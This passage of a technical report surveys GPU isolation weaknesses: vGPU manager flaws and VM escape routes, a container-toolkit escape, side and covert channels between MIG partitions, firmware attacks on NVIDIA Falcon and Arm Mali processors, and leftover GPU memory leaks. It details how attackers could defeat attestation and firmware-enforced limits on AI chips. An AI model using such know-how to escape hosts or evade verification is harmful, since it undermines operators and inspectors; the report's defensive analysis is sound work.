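| Whole GPU for one virtual machine | Hypervisor and IOMMU | The server, and sometimes links between GPUs |

Time slicing, the default, uses a hardware scheduler to give each program a turn on the cores. All the programs must run under the same operating system, and according to Colfax Research, a failure in one can crash the others. Multi-Process Service lets programs run at the same time, but it separates them poorly because it merges them into a single context, roughly the GPU's equivalent of a process.

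Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020, splits a chip into up to seven partitions. NVIDIA promises in its *MIG User Guide* that each one has "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system". vGPU divides the memory among virtual machines, which take turns on the cores in slices of a few milliseconds. An operator can combine the two by giving each virtual machine's vGPU its own MIG partition.

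A container doesn't divide the GPU, so operators can combine it with time slicing, Multi-Process Service or MIG. Even with MIG, containers depend on the host's kernel, but some customers have no stronger option. NVIDIA's GH200 joins an Arm CPU to a Hopper GPU, and NVIDIA's vGPU software doesn't support Arm. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) explain in *PAGE404* that a MIG partition inside a container is therefore the best separation available to customers sharing a GH200.

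Passthrough, which assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, removes the most shared code. The Virtual GPU Manager doesn't start in that mode, according to the slides for *Another Road Leads To The Host*, a 2021 talk at the Black Hat security conference. The customer still has to consider who used the GPU before, because data can remain in its memory.

### From the guest's driver to the host

A virtual machine running on a host is a guest. To programs inside the guest, a vGPU looks like a physical card, but the guest's driver needs the host's help to manage it. The Black Hat researchers worked out how the two communicate:

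1. An application in the guest sends a request to the guest's NVIDIA driver.
2. The guest's driver puts a message in a buffer that the host can read.
3. A plugin in the Virtual GPU Manager, a program running on the host, copies the message (at most 4,096 bytes), checks it and passes it to the code that handles requests of that type.
4. The manager reorganises the request and sends it to the host's kernel-mode driver as an ioctl.
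5. The host's driver carries out the request on the GPU.

NVIDIA may have changed details since 2021, but the weakness is in the basic design. A guest's administrator can replace its driver, so the vGPU manager has to treat every message from the guest as potentially hostile. If a malformed message makes the manager write outside a buffer or use freed memory, the attacker may be able to run code of their choosing on the host, outside the virtual machine. That code can also send ioctls to the host's kernel-mode driver, and a second flaw in that driver could give the attacker control of the entire machine.

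According to the InfoconDB abstract for *Another Road Leads to the Host: From a Message to VM Escape on NVIDIA vGPU*, the Black Hat team found three out-of-bounds writes, one flaw that allowed both reading and writing out of bounds, and an information leak in the manager. They also found a flaw in the kernel driver that let a guest write to any address in the host's kernel. The talk remains the main public precedent for an escape by this route.

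### The manager's record in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA has continued to fix the same kinds of flaws. The table also includes one flaw from the May 2026 bulletin in the driver's management of MIG partitions.

| Fixed | Flaw | Cause | Access needed | Stated or likely impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | CVE-2025-23245 | The manager's plugin let a guest reach resources that belong to the whole GPU | Guest | Denial of service |
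| July 2025 | CVE-2025-23284 | Overflow of the manager's stack | Guest | Possible code execution |
| July 2025 | CVE-2025-23285 | A guest could reach global resources | Guest | Denial of service |
| July 2025 | CVE-2025-23290 | A guest could read GPU-wide metrics that other virtual machines influence | Guest | Information disclosure |
| October 2025 | CVE-2025-23352 | The manager used a pointer before setting it | Guest | Possible code execution |
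| January 2026 | CVE-2025-33220 | Use after free in the manager's heap, its longer-lived memory | Guest | Code execution, higher privileges, tampering, disclosure, denial of service |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24200 | Use after free in the manager's stack memory | Low privileges; hard to trigger | Same as CVE-2025-33220 |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24201 | Out-of-bounds access in the manager | Local user | Tampering, disclosure, denial of service |
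| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24197 | Unsafe default settings when the driver rearranges MIG partitions | Low privileges | Data corruption or a hang; denial of service |

No working exploit for any of these flaws seems to have become public. VulDB's *NVIDIA GeForce Virtual GPU Manager use after free* lists none for the January flaw, and Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager の複数の脆弱性 (2026 年 5 月)* (2026) listed none for the May flaws shortly after the bulletin. CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2026-24200 either. This is weak reassurance, because fewer people have probably tried to attack the manager than the ordinary driver. Quarkslab needed only a laptop to attack the driver, whereas testing the manager takes a supported GPU and a virtualisation host. NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin included a critical flaw in the manager, which suggests that there were more flaws to find.

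The scores may also understate the danger. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* (2026) gives the May use-after-free 7.0 and marks its damage as confined to the vulnerable component. That marking is hard to defend if a guest can trigger the flaw and reach the host, because escape from a virtual machine is a standard example of damage that spreads. Changing only that setting would raise the score to 7.8. NVIDIA's description mentions only "an attacker", while the January notice specified a "malicious guest", so customers can't tell whether the marking is right.

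The same record lists affected versions for XenServer, VMware vSphere, Red Hat, Ubuntu and Microsoft's hypervisors, so a cloud company can't avoid the flaw by choosing another vendor's hypervisor. AhnLab lists the corrected vGPU releases as 20.1, 19.5 and 16.14. Only the cloud company can install the manager's part of the update. If a customer updates only the driver inside the virtual machine, the flawed manager keeps running on the host. Customers could easily misunderstand this because Cybersecurity Help's *Out-of-bounds write in NVIDIA Windows GPU Display Driver* files CVE-2026-24201 under the ordinary display drivers.

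### An escape through set-up software

The most serious public container escape of 2025 on a GPU server involved a fault in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, not in the GPU, its firmware or its driver. The toolkit gives a container access to the host's GPU and driver when the container starts.

To do this, the toolkit runs helper programs on the host with administrator rights. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one of these helpers inherited environment variables (settings that affect how a program runs) from the container's image. Customers write their own images, so they could choose settings that made the helper load their code. This would give them full control of the host and of every other customer's data and models on it. An attacker needed only to have their own container started on the machine, or to get a malicious image into someone else's supply chain.

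The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, scores 9.0, well above the manager flaws with published scores. It is a configuration error that can be exploited reliably, whereas the manager flaws require an attacker to corrupt memory in a useful way, which can fail. Wiz demonstrated the attack with a three-line build file and reported the flaw through the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz published the working exploit two days later. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw, and operators who couldn't update at once could switch off the helper.

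Patching the driver did not protect against this flaw. Wiz had found a similar one, CVE-2024-0132, in the same toolkit a year earlier. The company concludes that containers are not a strong barrier and recommends adding at least one stronger barrier around them, such as a virtual machine. Public evidence from 2025 supports this advice, since teams from Wiz and IBM demonstrated escapes from GPU containers that year and nobody publicly demonstrated an escape from a vGPU guest.

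### Leaks between partitions

Separate memory doesn't always keep activity in one MIG partition secret from another. If two partitions compete for some part of the chip, a program in one may be able to use tiny delays to work out what a program in the other is doing, which is called a side channel. In a covert channel, the two programs cooperate, with one causing delays on purpose and the other reading them as ones and zeros. A malicious library inside a victim's software could use a covert channel to send data out of a partition even without a network connection.

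*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reported the first such channel. All partitions on the Ampere chips the researchers tested share the last-level TLB, which stores recent address translations. On Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rents out MIG partitions, they sent data between partitions at up to 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8% accuracy. The channel still carried more than 25 kilobits per second while the victim was training a neural network. At 31 kilobits per second, an encryption key would take a fraction of a second to send, but the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take over a year. The researchers told NVIDIA in October 2022, and by publication they had heard only that the company had opened a ticket.

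The newer Hopper chips have a second generation of MIG, which NVIDIA designed to support confidential mode. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the IBM study's, tested it on an H100 and an H200. Each time a GPU program starts, the chip issues memory barriers, commands that make earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. A barrier in one partition slows certain reads in the others by less than 1%, which is still detectable. The team used these delays to identify which of 20 language models another partition was running, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false identifications) of 94.28%. For one small model, they also inferred the exact number of tokens (word fragments) in its answers 97.4% of the time.

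Those tests assumed a fixed batch size, such as one request at a time. A busy service that mixes many users' requests would probably be harder to spy on. On the older A100 and A30, starting a program doesn't trigger the barriers, so the side-channel attack fails, though the covert channel still works. The result could matter more in future, because NVIDIA lists confidential mode on a single partition as an official configuration. Gu, Levine and colleagues couldn't test that configuration because NVIDIA had not released a driver for it when they wrote.

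Nazaraliyev and colleagues found two more leaks on the GH200. Its hardware counts how often the GPU uses each region of the CPU's memory, so that the driver can move busy pages closer. All partitions share one pool of 256 counters, which two cooperating programs used to send 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. The partitions also share the driver that moves the pages, and its delays carried 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors. A spy could use those delays to identify a neighbour's workload with around 90% accuracy or better. In a test with 20 prompts on a small model, the spy estimated the number of tokens to within 4.6 on average. The method was less accurate across providers. A classifier trained on one provider's machine identified which of 20 models was running in 72% of trials on another provider's machine. The driver's delays also revealed what a neighbour was running on the CPU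 alone.

Putting the partitions in separate virtual machines may not stop the leaks. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, another team's attack, MIGraine, leaks through page faults even when each partition is a separate vGPU. Ordinary vGPUs leak as well. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) identified, with up to 91% accuracy, the web pages a virtual desktop user was viewing on an A10 GPU.

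NVIDIA told Jin, Guo and Zhang that their finding was not a bug, though it said newer chips would isolate the TLB better. It told the GH200 team that their leak was coarse and not a security issue, and that untrusted customers don't share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. The team replied that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and Nazaraliyev, 2025) also casts doubt on NVIDIA's claim about sharing, because it detected activity over NVLink between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud. Giving each customer a whole GPU may therefore not prevent leaks if the GPUs are connected.

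NVIDIA's position is a little inconsistent. In July 2025 it treated a guest's access to GPU-wide metrics as a vulnerability and fixed it, although those metrics also reveal only rough information about other customers' work. One likely reason is that software can hide a metric, whereas separating the GH200's counters would take new hardware. NVIDIA does have a point about severity, since none of these experiments recovered prompt text or model weights from a customer who wasn't cooperating with the attacker.

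### When a guest takes over the host

Suppose a customer renting a virtual machine with a vGPU exploits a flaw like CVE-2025-33220 in the manager, then takes over the host's kernel. The GPU's next report would contain the same hashes as before and pass the verifier's check, as it would after the driver attacks.

The other customers on the server suffer most, including those who never use the GPU, because outside confidential mode the intruder can now reach the memory of every virtual machine on the host. Those customers would be very unlikely to notice, because the intruder doesn't have to change anything inside their virtual machines.

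The cloud company has a better chance of noticing the attack, especially early on. Attempts to exploit memory errors often crash the targeted program, so a virtual GPU manager that keeps failing for one customer is worth investigating. ZeroPath, whose security notes are machine-written, likewise advises operators to watch guests for unexpected crashes and memory spikes. After taking over the host, the intruder can edit its logs and falsify the driver's readings. The company would then depend on evidence kept elsewhere, such as logs already copied to another machine or network traffic recorded outside the server.

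A customer on the same server who has a protected virtual machine and a whole GPU would be much safer, because confidential mode already treats the host as hostile.

If the inspector relies on host software to record which programs the chip runs, the intruder now controls that record. Even if the break-in is discovered, the inspector can't easily tell whether the owner was its victim or staged it, since an owner can create a virtual machine on their own server and attack from there. Limits enforced by the GPU's firmware would still hold after the host is taken over, but only if the firmware can withstand anything sent by an attacker who controls the host's driver.

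## Flaws in the firmware processors on the GPU

An attacker who controls the host can send anything to the GPU's firmware processors. Taking over those processors would let the attacker do things the host cannot, such as switching off limits that the firmware enforces. Researchers have taken over firmware processors on an older NVIDIA chip and on Arm's phone GPUs. A detailed study of the H100 found weaknesses in how the driver and the firmware communicate, but did not demonstrate a firmware takeover.

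### What the host cannot do itself

The kernel-mode driver has complete control of the host but not of the GPU. For example, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, when Ampere and earlier chips start up, only code at the GPU's highest security level can set up a write-protected region of memory and load content into it. Software on the CPU can't do this, whatever its privileges.

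In confidential mode, the driver can no longer read the GPU's protected memory directly and has to request the data it needs from the GSP. According to Gu and colleagues, the GSP encrypts the data and copies it to a buffer in ordinary memory, where the driver reads and decrypts it. Firmware on the GSP can therefore read memory that the host cannot read directly.

| Processor | Duties on an H100 | Source of its input | What an attacker might gain by taking it over |
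|---|---|---|---|
| FSP | Checks the GSP's loader at start-up | The driver's start-up message | The ability to start unapproved firmware on the GSP |
| GSP | Manages memory and work; agrees session keys with the driver | The kernel-mode driver | Other users' data; removal of limits set in firmware |
| SEC2 | Checks and decrypts incoming data and commands; wipes memory | The kernel-mode driver and CUDA's libraries | Decrypted data; skipped wipes; perhaps false attestation reports |

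The GSP takes requests only from the kernel-mode driver, but CUDA's unprivileged libraries can open their own channels to SEC2. In confidential mode, SEC2 can check a cryptographic tag on each command to make sure the host hasn't forged it. This check wouldn't stop a program inside the protected virtual machine, because the driver gives CUDA's libraries the key for making the tags. If SEC2 mishandles an unusual command, an ordinary program might be able to exploit the mistake.

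### What a signature proves about firmware

A valid signature shows that NVIDIA produced the firmware and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is free of bugs. Firmware that fails to check the length of a message can still have a valid signature.

The host supplies the firmware files, and a chip that checks only signatures accepts every version NVIDIA has signed. Unless the chip also refuses old versions, an attacker with administrator rights can replace the corrected firmware with an old version that has a known flaw. The chip then gives the flawed program privileges that it would not give to a program the attacker had written.

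### Falcon and its security levels

Both problems affected Falcon (Fast Logic Controller), a microcontroller that NVIDIA designed for its own chips. *Je Ne Sais Quoi*, a blog post by the independent researchers hexkyz and SciresM (2021), traces Falcon back to the video decoder of the G98, an early GPU series. NVIDIA later used Falcon for power management, video encoding, switching between programs and security. The Tegra X1, the NVIDIA chip in the Nintendo Switch, has ten Falcon units.

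In its basic form, a Falcon runs whatever code the host loads. Units with an added cryptographic coprocessor have three security levels:

- Non-secure code comes from the host, which can watch and control the processor while the code runs.
- Light-secure code has extra rights over memory outside the processor. Only heavy-secure code can start this mode.
- Heavy-secure code needs NVIDIA's signature. The processor shuts the host out while it runs, and according to Linux kernel documentation the code can reach almost everything on the chip.

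When the host asks a Falcon to start heavy-secure code, the processor's boot ROM checks the code's signature. Heavy-secure code can then check and start firmware on other Falcons. On an Ampere GPU, for example, a heavy-secure program on SEC2 checks the main GSP firmware and starts it at the light-secure level. An attacker who could run their own heavy-secure code on SEC2 could probably start a modified version of that firmware.

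The Falcon that hexkyz and SciresM studied checked firmware signatures with a secret key instead of a public one. It used the key to calculate the expected signature for the code, then compared the result with the signature supplied with the firmware. The same key could therefore also create valid signatures. Since the same NVIDIA firmware runs on every Tegra X1, each chip had to contain the secret needed to forge firmware for all the others.

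On an H100, the driver's start-up message to the FSP includes a public key and a signature, which suggests that the chip uses public-key signatures, the safer kind of scheme. An attacker who extracted everything from a chip that uses this scheme would still not have NVIDIA's private signing key.

### How two researchers broke it

The attack targeted TSEC, the Tegra Security Co-processor, which handles copy protection for video output. Nintendo also used it to generate a unique key for each Switch console. After other flaws had undermined the console's start-up sequence, Nintendo and NVIDIA rebuilt it around TSEC in system version 6.2.0 so that only TSEC could decrypt the next stage of the software.

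hexkyz, SciresM and several collaborators found flaws of very different kinds:

| Flaw | Cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover hash | A signed program left a secret-keyed hash in readable memory after checking it | An attacker could have the program calculate valid hashes for altered data |
| Stack overflow | The same program copied data without checking a length that the caller supplied | The attacker's instructions ran in heavy-secure mode |
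| False surroundings | A signed program checked the console's settings through the IOMMU, which the attacker controlled | The program decrypted protected software for the attacker |
| Boot ROM race | The ROM used working memory that earlier copy operations could still overwrite | Code of the attacker's choice ran in heavy-secure mode with any signature value |

The stack overflow shows both weaknesses of signatures. The program was NVIDIA's own and had a valid signature, but it used a number from an untrusted source without checking it. It was also the original version, from before 6.2.0, and the processor still ran it after Nintendo had switched to a newer version.

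The new program in 6.2.0 refused to run if the console's settings looked wrong. The researchers got around this without exploiting a memory error by putting copies of the expected settings where the program would read them. Version 7.0.0 fixed this by having TSEC bypass the IOMMU. Firmware that enforces a limit on an AI chip could have the same weakness if it relies on the host for facts such as the time or the number of connected chips.

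Software updates could not fix the boot ROM. Version 8.1.0 closed all the software flaws the researchers knew about, but they still extracted the new keys using the ROM flaw. They also recovered NVIDIA's signing key for TSEC and, by the same method, the separate signing key for the processor that manages the GPU's power. They describe the flaw as impossible to mitigate and say it affects every Falcon with the cryptographic coprocessor.

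NVIDIA had designed the ROM so that nobody could read its code, and the researchers never did. They worked out what it did from traces it left in memory and from debugging features that NVIDIA had only partly disabled. The two of them spent 300 to 400 hours on this, mostly in February 2019. The firmware on an H100 is also closed, which will slow an attacker down, but a state or a large company could put in many times that effort.

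### NVIDIA's notice of November 2021

hexkyz and SciresM published their account on 19 November 2021, more than two and a half years after their work on the ROM. NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2021) followed that month as a response to research on its Tegra chips, but it covered GPUs too.

The most serious flaw in it is CVE-2021-23201. According to the NVD entry, a user with elevated privileges may be able to "generate valid microcode" by finding, exploiting and loading vulnerable microcode. Microcode is NVIDIA's word for Falcon firmware, so an attacker could use a flawed signed program to produce new firmware that the chip accepts as genuine. The consequences include stolen or corrupted data and denial of service, and other components may also be affected.

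In February 2022, NVIDIA added to its description that the attack involves loading vulnerable microcode. The next day, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, raised its rating of the attack's complexity from low to high. That lowers the score from 8.2 to 7.5, the figure in INCIBE's *CVE-2021-23201* (2021).

Two related flaws score 4.1 each. According to a separate NVD entry, one could let a privileged user read protected information by loading vulnerable microcode. Vulners, a vulnerability database, describes the other as debugging mechanisms with insufficient access control. This fits the blog post, in which the researchers got much of their information about the ROM from leftover debugging features.

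An attacker needs administrator or kernel rights and direct access to the GPU, either on a machine without virtualisation or through passthrough. A compromised hypervisor also gives an attacker the necessary access. The affected GPUs are from the four generations before Ampere (Turing, Volta, Pascal and Maxwell) and include data-centre cards such as the V100. The affected Tegra chips are the X1, X1+, TX2 and Xavier.

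NVIDIA lists Ampere as unaffected. Ampere still has Falcon's three security levels, so the improvement is probably in the boot ROM or the signature scheme. On older chips, an update can replace flawed firmware but not the boot ROM. If hexkyz and SciresM are right that the boot ROM flaw can't be mitigated, the only complete fix is a newer chip.

### Who has administrator rights

Customers who share a GPU through vGPU software are unaffected because the host's software controls their access to the chip. Passthrough removes that control, which gives a customer with administrator rights in their own virtual machine direct access to the firmware processors. A cloud company that rents out whole V100s this way has customers who meet all of NVIDIA's conditions, so it has to consider what one of them might do to a GPU before the next customer gets it.

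An attacker who owns the chip meets the conditions from the day it arrives. The owner can also work in private with the machine disconnected from the network, repeat a failing attack for weeks, and ruin a few chips.

Severity scores hide this because they fall when an attack needs high privileges. CVE-2021-23201 would rise from 7.5 to 8.1 if administrator rights counted as no obstacle. If someone had already done the difficult part and shared the signing key, the attack would also no longer be complex, and the score would be 9.3. An inspector who ranked flaws by their published scores would put this one too low.

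Comparing the hashes in an attestation report with the reference manifest could catch forged firmware, but not an exploit of NVIDIA's own firmware while it runs. Firmware that an owner signs themselves passes the signature check, but its hash won't match the manifest unless the attacker also controls the code that takes the measurements or signs the report. The GPU generations affected in 2021 came before NVIDIA's confidential mode, which began with Hopper, so they don't have this report.

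### Arm's unsigned firmware

Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, have a microcontroller that schedules work and allocates resources. *MOLE* (Lu, Deng et al., CCS 2025) showed that the driver could load modified firmware onto this microcontroller without any check.

The targets were protected environments that researchers had built for Mali GPUs, such as StrongBox and CAGE. These systems are designed to protect data even if the operating system is hostile. A small protection layer keeps the data encrypted while the untrusted driver handles it, then decrypts it into memory that only the GPU can reach. The microcontroller counts as part of the GPU, so it can reach that memory too.

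The team first made modified firmware write a recognisable value to ordinary memory, which showed that the chip ran the firmware. In a second test, the firmware wrote the same value to protected memory, and the protection layer did not block it. In the full attack, the firmware waits until the data has been decrypted and then reads it. The attacker needs control of the operating system kernel, which these environments are supposed to withstand.

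*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025), which proposes a defence, reports that MOLE copies data out at over 40 megabytes per second. At that speed, a 4-gigabyte model, small enough for a phone, would leak in under two minutes. The paper also reports that MOLE can change an AI model's answers without visible signs.

Lu and colleagues see a dilemma in checking the firmware. The check has to happen inside the protection layer, because the attacker controls everything outside it. But the layer has about 5,000 lines of code and the firmware-related code has about 60,000, so moving all of that code inside would make the trusted code 13 times as large. That would undermine the main attraction of these designs, which is that they are small.

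Hasan proposes a smaller check in the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm CPU. The monitor would verify the vendor's signature and the version number, copy the firmware into place and lock that memory against changes. The verification took 1.34 milliseconds on average, but Hasan measured this in an emulation on Google Colab, so it is weak evidence of the speed on a real chip.

Hasan describes MOLE as a threat to cloud accelerators as well as phones, but the demonstrated attack does not support the claim about cloud accelerators. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already verify firmware signatures, and Lu and colleagues note that AMD does not allow modified firmware on the processor that schedules work on its GPUs. Hasan's check would bring Mali up to roughly that standard. It would block firmware that does not come from the vendor, but the protected environment would still depend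 on the vendor's firmware having no exploitable bugs.

Only MOLE's result carries over to an H100. The GSP can read protected memory by design, so an attacker who took it over through a bug could read that memory too, as the modified Mali firmware could.

### Messages between the driver and the GSP on an H100

The most likely route to such a takeover is the channel that carries the GSP's instructions. Gu and colleagues identified the messages on this channel using definitions of 1,588 command types in NVIDIA's development kit.

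The shared memory that carries the messages contains one queue of 63 slots for commands, another for replies, and a table of their addresses. To send a command, the driver encrypts the contents with a session key, adds an unencrypted header, and puts both in the command queue. The header contains a sequence number, the number of slots the message fills, a checksum, and an authentication tag that lets the GSP detect changes to the encrypted contents. The GSP fetches the message, checks and decrypts it, and carries out the command.

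Gu and colleagues read the unencrypted parts from the hypervisor, as a hostile host would. The unencrypted counters might let a host reorder, repeat or drop commands. When a message filled several slots, the number of slots was often enough to guess the type of command with high accuracy.

The timing of memory transfers between the driver and the GSP also leaks a little information. The team recorded all 4,394 transfers during the lifetime of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so a host that timed them could estimate their size. The team recommends making all transfers take the same time or adding random delays.

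SEC2's channels have similar gaps. The host can change the pointers that tell SEC2 where to find its next commands, but SEC2 would reject altered commands because their tags would be wrong. SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, so it can't protect the signal that a memory wipe has finished. The host can also read the driver's wipe orders. NVIDIA has created an encryption key for these orders, but the driver doesn't use it yet, so a fix may be coming.

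None of this gives an attacker control of the GSP or SEC2. Gu and colleagues studied the messages, not the firmware that handles them, and they do not report sending malformed messages to the firmware. They present command reordering only as a possibility. The sequence number in the header might let the GSP detect a missing or repeated command, but they do not report testing this. They couldn't examine how CUDA protects its own traffic because its libraries are closed-source. Their tests covered a single H100 with two driver versions.

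But the study does show where a more serious attack could start. The unencrypted counters put the GSP at risk as well as the driver, because the GSP must use them and the slot count to fetch a message before it can check that the message is genuine. If the firmware mishandled an impossible value in these fields, a hostile host could corrupt the GSP's memory without any of the session keys. Encrypting this information, as the team recommends, would remove most of this risk.

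Encrypting commands would not stop an attacker who owns the machine, because the attacker's own driver holds the session keys and can encrypt any command with any parameters. The only defense against that attacker is the firmware's own checks on up to 1,588 types of command.

### NVIDIA's newer processors

NVIDIA has replaced Falcon with processors based on RISC-V, an open design that any company can use and extend. Gu and colleagues describe the H100's FSP, GSP and SEC2 as RISC-V microcontrollers. According to hexkyz and SciresM, an NVIDIA speaker presented RISC-V in a 2016 keynote as the basis for the company's future security hardware, so the change was not simply a reaction to the 2021 disclosure.

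At the Black Hat conference in 2025, NVIDIA's Adam Zabrocki and a colleague described the protections on the new processors. Conference Intel's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* (2025), a short third-party summary of the talk, puts the number of RISC-V cores NVIDIA is shipping at more than a billion. It lists several defences:

- Control-flow integrity is a hardware check that a program jumps only to places its authors intended. It makes it much harder to use an overflow like the one in the Switch's signed program to run an attacker's instructions.
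- Memory tagging attaches a label to each block of memory and to each pointer, and the hardware stops an access if the labels don't match. This catches many overflows and uses of freed memory.
- Glitch protections guard against attackers who disturb the chip physically, for example through its power supply, to make it skip an instruction such as a signature check.
- A separation kernel is a very small operating system that divides a processor among programs and controls how they communicate, so that a flaw in one need not expose the others.

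NVIDIA wrote its separation kernel in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language whose tools can mathematically prove that code has certain properties, such as never writing outside a buffer. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than testing, which only finds bugs in the cases somebody tries.

The proof covers the separation kernel but not the programs that run on it, and the protection the kernel provides depends largely on how NVIDIA divides the work among those programs. If the GSP's entire resource manager runs as a single program, an attacker who takes it over already manages the GPU's memory and has little need to escape the kernel's isolation. The summary doesn't specify which firmware on which GPUs uses the kernel.

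The defences against memory errors would also not have stopped every attack on the Switch. The program that decrypted Nintendo's software while being fed false readings worked exactly as written. An owner trying to defeat a limit on a chip would also look for design mistakes of this kind, such as a counter that returns to zero after a reset or a maintenance command that switches off a check.

People still find flaws in NVIDIA's firmware, as the September 2026 bulletin shows. But such bulletins usually give only a cause and a possible consequence, which isn't enough to tell whether an attacker could take over the whole processor.

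Neither the Falcon attack, MOLE nor the H100 study achieved a full takeover of a current data-centre GPU's firmware, which would be much stronger evidence. This is only mildly reassuring, because anyone with a games console could practise on a Falcon, but an H100 costs far more and few researchers have one to risk, while a data-centre owner has thousands.

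## Data left behind in shared GPU memory

An attacker may be able to read another user's data without taking over the firmware or the driver, if the GPU gives the attacker's program memory that still holds that data because it was not cleared. Researchers did this on AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs with a program of fewer than ten lines, and used it to follow a chatbot's replies to someone else.

### What counts as residue

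Residue is data that a later program can read because nobody cleared it. For example, a GPU program may process part of a confidential model and leave its intermediate values in memory when it finishes. The next program to receive that memory is authorized to read it, so it can read those values without bypassing any access controls.

A broken access check, by contrast, lets a program reach memory it should not be able to open, as with the AMD driver flaw that exposed neighbouring control registers. A stricter check would fix this but would not clear leftover data.

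Data left in GPU memory gives an attacker the exact values, although they may be incomplete or out of order. A side channel only lets the attacker infer the data, as in the *GPU.zip* attack, which exploited GPU image compression to let a malicious web page work out another page's pixels.

Operating systems dealt with this problem in main memory long ago. According to *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016), a process that reads main memory before writing to it is guaranteed to find zeros. GPUs, which manage their own memory, gave no such guarantee.

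### Earlier leaks on NVIDIA GPUs

The first demonstrations were on NVIDIA hardware. In *CUDA Leaks*, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) tested the then-current Fermi and Kepler generations using only standard CUDA instructions. They found leftover data in the GPU's large main memory, in the small, fast memory next to its cores, and in "spilled" registers. Registers are the tiny storage slots a core calculates with, and a program that needs more of them than the chip provides spills the excess into main memory. In a case study, the team recovered both the secret key and the original text from a GPU program that performed AES encryption.

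NVIDIA's documentation did not specify what happened to memory after a program released it. Di Pietro and colleagues suspected that manufacturers had put speed ahead of security, since clearing memory after every program takes time. They also pointed out that the closed-source driver had taken over the operating system's job of isolating users from one another, but had not received the same outside scrutiny.

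*A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) reports that server, consumer and mobile GPUs were all vulnerable. The GPUs also tended to return the same addresses repeatedly, which helped an attacker predict where the data would be.

Clearing the memory properly proved difficult. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes an earlier study that tried five clean-up methods on virtualised GPUs, four of which still left sensitive data in main memory. NVIDIA strengthened its clearing from the Maxwell generation onwards, and the new protections performed well in the 2019 paper's own tests on a TITAN X card. A full reset cleared every type of memory tested on that card, but took 975 milliseconds. An operator could accept that delay between two customers, but not between two GPU programs,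 because an AI model launches dozens of them for every word it writes.

The problem persisted in NVIDIA's software despite the company's improvements. In June 2024, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2024-0089, a flaw in its Windows driver that could reveal information from a previous client or another process. stack.watch's *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Windows* (2024) attributes the flaw to improper initialisation.

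### LeftoverLocals

The best-known case of leftover data affected GPUs from other manufacturers. Tyler Sorensen of the security company Trail of Bits discovered that several GPUs did not clear local memory between programs. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) disclosed the flaw, CVE-2023-4969, on 16 January 2024.

Local memory is the small, fast area that NVIDIA calls shared memory. Each compute unit, a group of cores that work together, typically has 16 to 64 KB of it. Programs copy frequently used values there because reading them from the GPU's main memory is much slower.

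The programming frameworks allocate local memory anew for each program and do not guarantee that its contents will either survive until the next program or be erased. Reading local memory before writing to it is undefined behaviour, which means that the standard does not specify the result. Under these rules, a manufacturer could skip clearing the memory to save a little time at every launch. However, Trail of Bits argues that the affected platforms broke a rule in the specification of Vulkan, a widely used GPU programming framework, which forbids implementations from weakening an operating system's guarantees about whether one process can see another's memory.

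The test for the flaw uses two programs that belong to different users:

1. The writer fills all of local memory with a recognisable number, such as 123, and finishes.
2. The listener starts next, reads local memory without having written anything to it, and copies what it finds to ordinary GPU memory.
3. The listener's half on the CPU searches the copy for the number. If it turns up reliably, the GPU is vulnerable.

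GPUs generally run one program to completion before starting the next, so a program that reads the shared memory finds it as the previous program left it. The test recovered leftover data between separate users on a Linux server and between containers. Neither program needs special privileges, and nothing logs the reads, so a victim has almost no way to notice them.

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), a paper version of the same work, reports testing 11 devices from seven vendors, but its tables list 14 devices. Eight of the 14 leaked data: three from Apple, three from AMD and two phones with Qualcomm chips. Three devices with Arm GPUs returned nonzero values, but never the number that the writer program had stored, and Arm concluded that the values did not come from another process. The NVIDIA, Intel and Imagination devices returned only zeros.

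A manufacturer's other GPUs may leak data even if one tested device does not. The researchers found no leak on the Imagination GPU they tested, but Google later told them it had seen the leak on others. The only NVIDIA card the researchers tested was an RTX 4070, a consumer model, so the evidence that NVIDIA's data-centre chips don't leak is mainly the company's own statement that its devices were unaffected.

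### How much leaks

The amount that leaks depends on the size of the GPU. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large desktop card, has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, so the listener can copy about 5.5 MB each time it runs.

The attack targeted a chatbot with 7 billion parameters and about 33 layers. Each layer runs as at least one GPU program and refills local memory with new values. If the listener ran after every layer, it could collect 5.5 MB each time, or about 181 MB in total.

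Trail of Bits gives this as the leak per query, but it is the amount for one pass through the model. A language model normally makes a new pass for every token, so the listener could collect up to this amount many times during a long reply. The figure is a maximum because it assumes that every layer fills all of local memory and that the listener never misses a chance to read it.

### Why 4 KB was enough

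Even 181 MB is far less than the data the model processes, because many single layers have weights and inputs of hundreds of megabytes. The attacker therefore stole only what they couldn't obtain elsewhere.

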